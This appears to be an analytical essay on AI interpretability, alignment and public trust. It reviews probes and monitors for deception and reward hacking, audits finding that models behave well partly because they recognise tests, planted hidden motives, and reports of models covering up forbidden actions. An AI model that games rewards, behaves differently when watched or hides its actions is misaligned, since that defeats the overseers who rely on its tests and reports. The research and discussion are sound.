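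That is good evidence against the claim that training on an internal signal always ruins it, but weaker evidence about deception. The researchers could check their probes against independent facts, because a false claim about a historical date is false whatever the model's activations look like. If a probe for hidden motives stopped working, there might be no independent facts to reveal the failure.

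Byrnes describes another design, inspired by human compassion. People can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond in some way to the brain's own beliefs. According to Byrnes, this does not immediately corrupt those beliefs because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately, and the reward acts directly only on desires. Training could change the desires of an AI system with the same division without putting direct pressure on the part that the detector reads. Today's language models have no such division. Byrnes also warns that indirect pressure would remain, that human social instincts often fail in this way, and that the approach might not work.

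Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. Training tools have to run constantly, so they must use little compute, while a test before release can use slower tools that need more, such as activation oracles. In the arithmetic example, a second detector that also finds three-quarters of bad models would be expected to catch about four of the remaining five, provided that its misses are unrelated to the first detector's. If both detectors rely on the same assumption about how models store information, the second may miss all five. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and describes its proposals as hypothetical until they have been tested much more.

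### Control and alignment

There is fairly strong evidence that findings about a model's internals help developers control it. Developers have used such findings to find bad data, to change a model's choice by steering it at a single token, and to reduce its false claims. The control is imprecise because one steering vector can alter several behaviours, but developers can measure the side effects and stop using a vector that causes harm.

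Better tools for controlling a model leave open who will use them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter users' requests and steer the model, without telling those users, to avoid helping with frontier model development. After a strongly negative reaction, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours, Zvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and the system now visibly switches such users to a different model. The original policy would have given Anthropic more control over the model and left users with less understanding of what they were using.

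Reflection training shows that control and alignment can also conflict. In the evaluation with hidden instructions, the improvement came almost entirely from answers in which the model refused the instruction and told the user about it. The model became more honest but less obedient to whoever had written the instruction. Most people would welcome that when the instruction is to deceive a client, but the same tendency would be a serious problem if the model misjudged a legitimate instruction.

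The evidence for alignment is much weaker. Alignment has to hold in unfamiliar situations, whereas pushing a model toward a behavior works only while someone keeps doing it. Correcting the mismatched translations removed a bad habit, but no one had suggested that the model spoke Russian because of an unwanted goal. Reflection training comes closest, because it changed what the model did when no one had asked it to reflect, and on one evaluation the researchers could show which concepts were responsible. But the third premise requires researchers to start with a model that has a known unwanted goal, remove the goal and confirm with an independent method that it is gone, and the researchers did not do this.

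## How much of the alignment problem understanding would solve

According to Hyperdimensional, many people expect that if somebody "solved" interpretability, developers could switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, find out exactly why it did something strange, and monitor it in use with a near-perfect "brain scan". They expect this to solve many of the hardest problems in AI safety, or bring them much closer to being solved.

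That expectation rests on the fourth premise, that knowledge of how a model works is what alignment now lacks. Some readers of Cammarata's essay on readable neurons clearly accepted this premise. One OpenAI employee wrote that alignment could now start to become a "normal science". Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the essay is good work but sees no sign in it that anyone will soon have alignment under control. Even complete success in reading neurons would help with some parts of alignment much more than with others.

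### Four parts of alignment

To align an AI system, developers have to decide which values it should follow, instil them, check that it learned them, and make sure it keeps them when conditions change. Suppose a city trains an AI agent to allocate public housing. The city must first decide whether a family that has waited nine years should come before one that joined the list last month and has a sick child.

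An explanation of the agent can improve that argument. If officials learn that the agent treats a sick child as equal to four years of waiting, residents can object to that trade-off, just as students in England objected once they knew how an algorithm had set their grades. But residents who agree on what the agent does can still disagree about whether it is fair. No measurement of the agent can settle whether the council, the people on the waiting list, or the company that built the agent should decide.

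Next, the city has to instil the values it has chosen in the agent. If it trains the agent on past decisions, and past officials favoured people who wrote fluent letters, the agent may learn to do the same. Researchers who looked inside the agent might find that it relies on fluency and trace the habit to the old files, much as Anthropic traced Claude Opus 4.6's unwanted Russian to badly translated examples. But the city could also find the habit by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in how fluently they are written.

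Explanation helps more when the city checks the result, because an agent can make the right decisions for the wrong reasons. OpenAI says measuring alignment means finding out how far people can trust a model in every situation it might encounter, and accepts that nobody can test them all. It samples a model's behaviour through fixed sets of tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. If researchers knew that the housing agent was responding to fluency, they could predict how it would treat an applicant who uses an interpreter without testing such a case.

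The last part is keeping the values in place. After a flood, the agent might face hundreds of applicants who have lost their documents, a situation that never occurred in its training. Or the city might retrain it to work faster and, in doing so, change the mechanism that researchers had explained. A correct explanation would help people predict how the agent would behave after a flood, but after retraining somebody would have to check whether the explanation still held.

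### Finding a fault and showing that there is none

A tool that is usually wrong can still help an investigator find a fault, provided that somebody can check its suggestions. The auditors who used natural language autoencoders failed in most runs, yet one successful run was enough to reveal the planted motive. Showing that there is no fault requires a much more reliable tool, one that would have found a fault if there had been one.

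Both jobs are harder when faults are rare. Suppose a detector reads an agent's activations, catches 99% of its bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of its harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 is bad, the expected results for a million actions are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1%. The general formula, with *r* for the share of actions that are bad, *s* for the share of bad actions the detector catches and *f* for its false-alarm rate, is

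P(bad | alarm) = *rs* / [ *rs* + (1 − *r*)*f* ]

Because *r* is so small, false alarms far outnumber true ones. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, finding the 99 bad actions would take about 840 hours.

The detector is still useful because actions that trigger an alarm are about a hundred times as likely to be bad as the average action. Developers can therefore save a slower, more expensive check for the 1% of actions that trigger one. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 98 bad actions and 100 harmless ones would still be flagged, so about half the flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, because if one check flags a harmless security test as an attack, the other may well flag it too.

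The same detector does far better where bad behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, efficient enough to run in real time, for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). If an agent cheated in 34% of attempts, as Claude Fable 5.2 did on one programming task, 98% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be right. Developers therefore can't tell much from a claim that a detector is "99% accurate" unless they know how often the behaviour occurs where they will use it.

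### What a clean result is worth

The column without alarms has one bad action among almost 990,000, which looks much more reassuring. That count depends on the 99% figure, which somebody must have measured on bad actions they already knew about.

The same problem arises when auditors inspect a whole model and find nothing. Let *p* be the probability, before the inspection, that the model has an unwanted aim, and *m* the probability that the inspection would miss it. If the inspection never raises a false alarm, the probability that the aim is there despite the clean result is

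*pm* / ( *pm* + 1 − *p* )

If *p*, the probability that a model has an unwanted aim, is 20%, a clean result from an inspection that misses half of all such aims lowers it to 11%. An inspection that misses a tenth lowers it to 2.4%, and one that misses a hundredth lowers it to 0.25%. The value of a clean result therefore depends almost entirely on *m*, the share of unwanted aims the inspection misses, and nobody knows *m* for aims that arise in ordinary training.

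Researchers can estimate *m* by planting flaws, but they would need to plant many. The pre-deployment audit described earlier caught all three of the models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%. To show that an audit misses fewer than one unwanted aim in a hundred, it would have to catch about 300 in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to planted aims like those in the test, and natural ones might be harder to find.

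Neel Nanda raises the same difficulty in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay that answers Amodei's case for interpretability. Nanda asks how researchers who found no sign of deception would know that they hadn't just missed it, and whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, 99%, or 99.99%. Their chance of finding an unwanted aim depends on which parts they understand as well as how much. If they understood a random half of a network and the aim was in one place, they would have an even chance of finding it. But current tools work best on things that are common and easy to name, so the half they understand will not be random, and a rare and peculiar aim is more likely to be in the other half.

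In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggests a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with anything hidden in it. They would then have a model built entirely from known parts and wouldn't need to search it for deception. But this is far off. Another reader replies that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny pieces of a model that researchers have tried to explain. In a further reply, a reader points out that 99.9% of a model would include a very long list of rules of thumb, each sensible alone, and that nobody knows what they might do together.

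### The ambitious and pragmatic programmes

Amodei argued in April 2025 that behaviour alone cannot rule out deceit. He compared testing a model by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists, which might be informative but isn't reliable. He also thought that opacity had polarised the debate about risk. Because nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, some people base their fears on theory and others dismiss those fears for lack of evidence. In his plan, developers would work like a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a treatment and scans again to see whether it worked. Unlike a tumour, however, a model may learn during training to evade the scan. Amodei conceded that a gap remained between theory and practical value.

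Nanda once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. His main objection is that its supporters apply a double standard. They rightly point out that a clever system could fake its behaviour, but assume that internal methods have no equally deep flaws. Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable (roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe) against a system much smarter than people. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, though he says he cannot predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might discover. That caveat matters more now than when he wrote it, because AI already does a good part of the labelling and auditing in this field.

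In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a change along these lines in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now begin with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested. Then they choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem in a current model that should show whether they are getting closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail.

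One reason was that progress on full reverse-engineering had disappointed the team. Sparse autoencoders left persistent errors, and the team had spent much of 2024 improving scores for reconstruction and sparsity without learning much about whether the method was useful. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts also compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Another reason was that models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as recognising when they are being tested.

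Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Like the blackmail experiment, it showed that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests rose from 0% to about 8%. The team did this without needing to understand most of what Sonnet was doing. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

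Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that proxy tasks have a weakness too. A lie detector that responds only when a model thinks "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss every lie the model had planned more carefully.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives a personal defence of the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares experiments on behaviour to finding a software bug by making the program print messages as it runs. Each message gives the programmer only a little information, which is easy to misinterpret. A debugger, which displays the program's internal state, exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. This matters because future systems may be very different from today's, and because a system's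 values need to hold under new conditions.

Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding he and his colleagues can devise, and that full understanding may be impossible. One commenter thinks it clearly is, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and to answer even one question with certainty they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. This is the problem of the clean result again. Gao's programme doesn't solve it, but might still greatly lower the miss rate.

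Critics of the pragmatic programme think it gives up too much. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what larger plan it belongs to. Ambitious work might one day guarantee that an AI system is reporting its beliefs honestly, whereas pragmatic work seems only to improve existing strategies somewhat. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. This is a fair defence of curiosity, but it applies equally well to almost any basic research, and it gives no particular reason to expect a comparable theory of neural networks, or to expect one in time to help with alignment.

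Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards the pragmatic approach. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. Over the past year it has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of detail. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

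Lindsey gives two practical reasons. Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the text will miss more. And after Claude and other systems attacked real people and computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These reasons support a narrower version of the fourth premise. Safety teams today lack answers to specific questions about particular episodes, and internal methods can supply them.

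*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes judging interpretability research by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. Both camps could meet this standard. A complete map of a network or a crude probe would pass easily if it allowed a developer to decide whether to release a model.

### The case against the whole strategy

Dan Hendrycks and Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability altogether in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They see large models as complex systems whose important properties emerge from a vast number of weak connections, like the weather or the human mind. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a person by counting neurons. People often can't explain their own choices either. A driver, for example,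 may not be able to say in a sentence why they picked one parking space over the next.

Their strongest argument is that any readable summary of a leading model must leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary will also tend to omit the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

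They also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one kind of task. Those parts explained the model's behaviour less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott say a decade of such work has yielded roughly zero returns, and they want the field to receive fewer resources.

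The argument from size is convincing against any short account of a whole model, but much weaker against a short answer to a narrow question. Nobody can summarise Opus 4.6 in a paragraph, but one sentence can explain why it sometimes answered in Russian. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they disagree with mechanistic researchers about the level at which to start. They favour *representation engineering*, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 was similar to this.

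In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the claim that large networks are beyond understanding. He argues that they are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they ought to be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on. But he agrees with the sceptics that interpretability had produced no success story in safety by August 2025. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody examined the model's activations. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would put most of his effort into adversarial testing and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

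Later work has partly answered him. The audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both examined the model's internals and found something developers needed to know about a model people were going to use.

Another worry is that understanding models will help companies build more powerful ones sooner. A commenter on Nanda's essay complains that heavy investment in interpretability and testing has led to "lots of capabilities work". Potts gives good evidence for this, though he counts it as success. Research on how models continue repeated patterns led to better designs for some newer kinds of network, and research on how models track word order helped make very long prompts possible. Amodei said that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

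The size of this effect is hard to estimate because companies improve their models in many other ways, and it also depends on the research. A general theory of how networks learn would probably speed up everything, while a probe that flags attempts to hide an action would do little to make a model better at mathematics. The objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field has produced almost no returns, unless the returns have all gone to capabilities.

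The same reader also fears what would happen if interpretability worked extremely well while the rest of alignment remained unsolved. For example, a precise tool for changing an agent's goals would work just as well for a council that wanted the housing agent to favour the council's own voters.

### Methods that do not look inside

Developers already do much of their alignment work without reading activations. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, that explains in ordinary language how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of the team responsible, describes how the team develops training methods, environments and data to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, then tests the result in a broad range of circumstances.

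The constitution covers the first two parts of alignment, deciding on values and instilling them, though one company chose the values. It also allows for failure in the third part, confirming that the model has those values. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight, because a model may have flawed values that nobody has noticed. Developers would need that rule less if they could confirm a model's values by inspection.

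*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the best evidence of how much training and testing can achieve without examining a model's internals. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, caving in to a user's mistaken belief, and answering confidently when unsure. Five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score, and all five could see one another's results.

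Each test measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the new method closed. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root. An agent's method therefore had to improve on every test to score above zero. For example, a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero.

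For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had made proposals for, though the researchers had only one attempt and could not revise it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

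Most of the agents' methods changed how the model was trained and needed no knowledge of its internals. About three-quarters used the model's own outputs as training material. For instance, to stop the model caving in to users, nearly all the methods had it write answers that held to the truth and then trained it on them. For jailbreaks, however, the agents combined training with editing the "refusal direction", a direction in the activations that governs whether a model refuses a request. Interpretability researchers had discovered that direction in 2024, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate methods that rely on interpretability from those that don't.

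Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Trained on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations that test for misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

All of this depends on having a test that measures the failure, because an agent can't reduce a failure that doesn't affect its score. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no such test. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a test of 500. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

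Alignment research also includes work that no test can score, such as judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then release a misaligned model believing they had aligned it. This could happen even if no AI system were scheming. Interpretability might expose some of these errors, but if AI agents also do the interpretability research, their explanations may contain similar errors.

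### What a view inside adds

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier critique, argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. The evidence mostly supports this for failures that are easy to provoke and recognise. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effect of editing a prompt as well from the conversation alone as with any tool for inspecting the model's internals. In the auditing game of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, auditors who could search the right training data did well without reading activations.

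Examining a model's internals has been more useful where its behaviour had become a poor guide, as with Sonnet 4.5's perfect score. More realistic tests might also have exposed that problem, but OpenAI notes that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. Internal methods can also be much cheaper, as Goodfire's probes for false claims were. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls probes a "really boring technique" that works.

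Even a weak internal tool can be valuable if it misses different cases from the other checks. Suppose that 100 models have an unwanted aim and that behavioural tests catch 80 of them. The other 20 escape because they recognise the tests. A second set of tests that those 20 also recognise will catch none of them. A tool that reads activations and finds only 40% of unwanted aims would catch about eight of the 20, as long as it does no worse on models that recognise tests. Researchers could check that condition by planting the same flaws in many models, running both kinds of check on each model, and counting how often both miss the flaw in the same model.

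## Whether distrust of black-box AI will fade within a decade

A tool that finds eight more flawed models in every hundred matters to a safety team, but most people will never hear of it. The forecast that distrust of "black box" AI will fade by the end of 2036 depends on the public's attitudes too. Nobody could check the forecast as stated, because it doesn't specify whose distrust will fade or why.

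### Whose distrust, and why it might fade

Distrust of black-box AI could fade within a decade among radiologists, for example, and persist among everyone else, because people distrust it for different reasons. Researchers who distrust a language model usually worry that it has an aim their tests have missed. Regulators worry that they have to take a company's word for what its system does. Professionals such as radiologists and loan officers answer for decisions they make with a system's help, so they need to know when to overrule it. Members of the public rarely see the evidence, and they may distrust the company or fear for their jobs without thinking much about how the system works.

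People might come to trust AI because somebody has explained it, because it has a good record, or because they have got used to it. Chess players trust Stockfish on its record, and most passengers trust a lift out of habit. Explainability research would deserve the credit only if people trusted AI because they, or somebody they had reason to believe, understood it. These causes can mix. When Anthropic used explanations of a model's activations to trace its unwanted answers in Russian to faulty data, users would have noticed only that the model made fewer mistakes, so their trust would seem to rest on its record.

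To separate the causes of trust, researchers could show one group of users explanations of a system's answers, show another group its error rates, and give a third group only more time with it. They could then compare how often each group follows the system when it is right and when it is wrong. If error rates worked as well as explanations, trust would not depend on understanding the system.

### Forecasts with dates

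In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, which means between April 2030 and April 2035. Both timelines end before the end of 2036.

The goal for 2027 looks out of reach on present evidence. Even auditors who could read activations as text missed the planted motive in most runs of Anthropic's auditing game. It will be hard to judge fairly whether the goal has been met even at the end of 2027, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems and so nobody can tell how many would be "most" of them.

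*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, also gives a range of five to ten years, which it attributes to "AI companies". Its source is Amodei's essay, so this is not a separate forecast. Amodei heads a company that invests in interpretability and hopes to sell it.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger group in 2023, made up of people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, defined as a correct explanation of its internal decision-making in a form that people can understand. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports 912 answers to this question.

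| Answer about 2028 | Probability it stands for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 5% |

The shares total 101% because of rounding. Using the midpoint of each answer's range, the average is about 36%. These researchers answered before companies released models that reason at length in writing. Users now have much more to read, but the written reasoning often leaves out what caused the answer, and in the newest models it has become a less reliable guide to that cause. With 2028 about a year away, the sceptical majority looks right so far.

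Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was an even chance, even though a single such system would satisfy the condition and 2043 is seven years after the forecast's deadline. About 69% of respondents thought that systems in 2043 would probably still behave in ways that surprise people.

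These answers deserve only modest weight. About 15% of the people the researchers contacted took part, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns that expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster. Small wording changes in other survey questions also changed the answers a great deal.

### Trust that rests on a trial

In medicine, an AI system has earned trust without a full explanation of how it works. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI software. Without the software, two radiologists read every mammogram. With it, the software decided whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two and helped them spot suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with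 the software and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

The researchers mainly wanted to know about *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They decided in advance that the software must not raise the rate by more than 20%. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The range of plausible ratios ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software narrowly passed. The trial does not establish that the software reduces interval cancers.

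This evidence does not depend on anyone knowing why the software flags a particular mammogram. A fluent explanation can persuade a doctor that a wrong answer is right, but a missed cancer will usually be discovered within a few years, however convincing the explanation was. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A hospital that refused the software until somebody could explain it would probably miss cancers in the meantime.

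The benefit does not seem to be limited to Sweden. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with human readers on almost 116,000 cases from five screening services. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 7.54 for the first human reader, and it did well at all five services despite differences in their patients and procedures. It would also have called back more women for further tests, 6.5% instead of 5.5%.

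But a trial supports trust only in what the researchers tested. The Swedish trial used version 1.7.0 of the Transpara software, according to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. The first women joined in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. Few language models would still be in use after nearly five years. Anthropic, for example, went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 in about a year.

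The software can also affect its users' judgement differently when the patients change. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

| | Cancers found (of 379) | Women without cancer correctly cleared (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) |
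| Radiologists with AI | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) |

With AI support, the radiologists made more correct decisions overall, 610 instead of 562, but they missed 23 more cancers. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, AI support increased the number of cancers found. The developers had calibrated the software for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it seems to have made the radiologists more cautious about flagging cancer, as suits that setting. The missed cancers are a reason to repeat the test when conditions change, but not to reject the software, because no hospital screens a population in which half the women have cancer.

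Trials are less reliable for language models than for mammography software, because language models often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Doctors can also check the mammography software's results through biopsies and follow-up, but if an AI agent allocates housing or writes its own safety report, nobody may ever learn which of its decisions were wrong. Trials can therefore justify trust in many narrow tools, but they remove little of the need to explain general-purpose agents, which are the systems that alignment researchers worry about.

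### What explanations do to the people who read them

Explanations could help professionals if they made it easier to tell good advice from bad. Making people more trusting is a different effect, and researchers can easily mistake one for the other. Suppose that an AI advises a user on 100 yes-or-no questions, and that the user gives the opposite answer whenever they reject its advice. If the AI is right *n* times, and the user accepts a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones, the number of correct decisions is

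*na* + (100 − *n*)(1 − *b*)

| Effect of the explanation | *a* | *b* | Correct decisions if the AI is right 80 times | Correct decisions if the AI is right 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 62 | 46 |
| The user accepts more advice of every kind | 90% | 90% | 74 | 42 |
| The user can better tell right from wrong | 90% | 50% | 82 | 66 |

An explanation that only makes the user more likely to accept the AI's answers improves results when the AI is good and worsens them when it is bad. A researcher who tested only the good AI would conclude that the explanation had helped, even though the user now catches 2 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 6. When the explanation helps the user recognise mistakes, the user and the good AI together do better than the AI would alone.

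Explainability is only weakly linked to trust in AI. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, which means that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and few concerned AI that writes text.

Explanations add even less to people's performance. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments in which people chose between set answers. People who had an AI's advice with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help, but only 0.09 higher than people who had the same kind of advice without an explanation. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had the explanation would outscore a randomly chosen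 person who had only the advice about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Even that may overstate the advantage. It was 0.05, which could easily be chance, in the experiments with the soundest methods and 0.28 in those with the weakest. Haag also compared three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution, and found no clear difference between them.

Studies of doctors have had similar results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which tested whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In some experiments, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

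*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports more favourable results. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments, and 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses. However, many of these studies compared clinicians before and after they received the AI's help, which counts any benefit of the advice itself as a benefit of the explanation. Haag's figures of 0.52 and 0.09 indicate how large that error can be.

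The results are poor partly because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people judged answers from a language model. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of brain scans in which detailed, fluent reasons from GPT-4 led readers to defer to it even when its recommendation was wrong. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), interfaces with explanations increased users' trust and sense of understanding, which partly explained why they relied on the system too much.

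Some explanations help people judge better. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions and could delegate any task to an AI. Those who were first given an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. Jackson and colleagues also found two studies in which explanations of wrong advice made clinicians trust the system less, as they should have. A flawed explanation can reveal that an answer is wrong if the reader knows enough to notice the flaw.

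Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of people who rely too much on automated advice. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions, and that getting users to check the advice themselves works better. For instance, a hospital could ask a doctor to name one reason the AI might be wrong before accepting its diagnosis. Researchers in DARPA's programme had already found that users liked explanations more than they benefited from them.

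These results are evidence against current explanations more than against the idea of explaining AI. Researchers seldom checked whether the explanations were faithful, and an explanation that does not match the cause of a mistake is unlikely to expose it. Better interpretability could produce more faithful explanations, but researchers would still have to show that readers use them well, because a faithful explanation can be just as reassuring as a false one to someone who does not examine it.

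### More use without more trust

In the United States, trust in AI has not risen with use. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a March poll of 1,397 adults. The share who use AI for research had risen from 37% to 51% in a year, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The share who trust AI's information most or almost all of the time was virtually unchanged at 21%. A year is a short time, and late adopters may be more sceptical than early ones, but these figures do not support the idea that people come to trust AI by using it.

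Other American surveys point the same way or show a decline:

| Question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 21% (2023), 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Open to AI as part of their own medical care | 52% (2024) | 42% (2026) |
| AI does more harm than good in daily life | 44% (2025) | 55% (2026) |

The earlier figures on businesses come from Gallup, and the latest from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The medical figures come from Ohio State University's medical centre, as reported in the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026), and the last row is from Quinnipiac. Trust in businesses rose by ten points between 2023 and 2025, although ordinary users had no better explanation of how AI works by the end of that period. It then fell in the year when interpretability researchers published some of their most readable results.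 Public opinion therefore appears to change for reasons other than explainability.

Fears about AI's effects may matter more than its opacity. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% of Americans called AI bad for society in an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computers, and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost. Explaining how a model works will not reassure someone who expects it to take their job. Explanations might do more to ease the worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, which most Americans expressed in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, because researchers might one day be able to tell what AI systems are trying to do.

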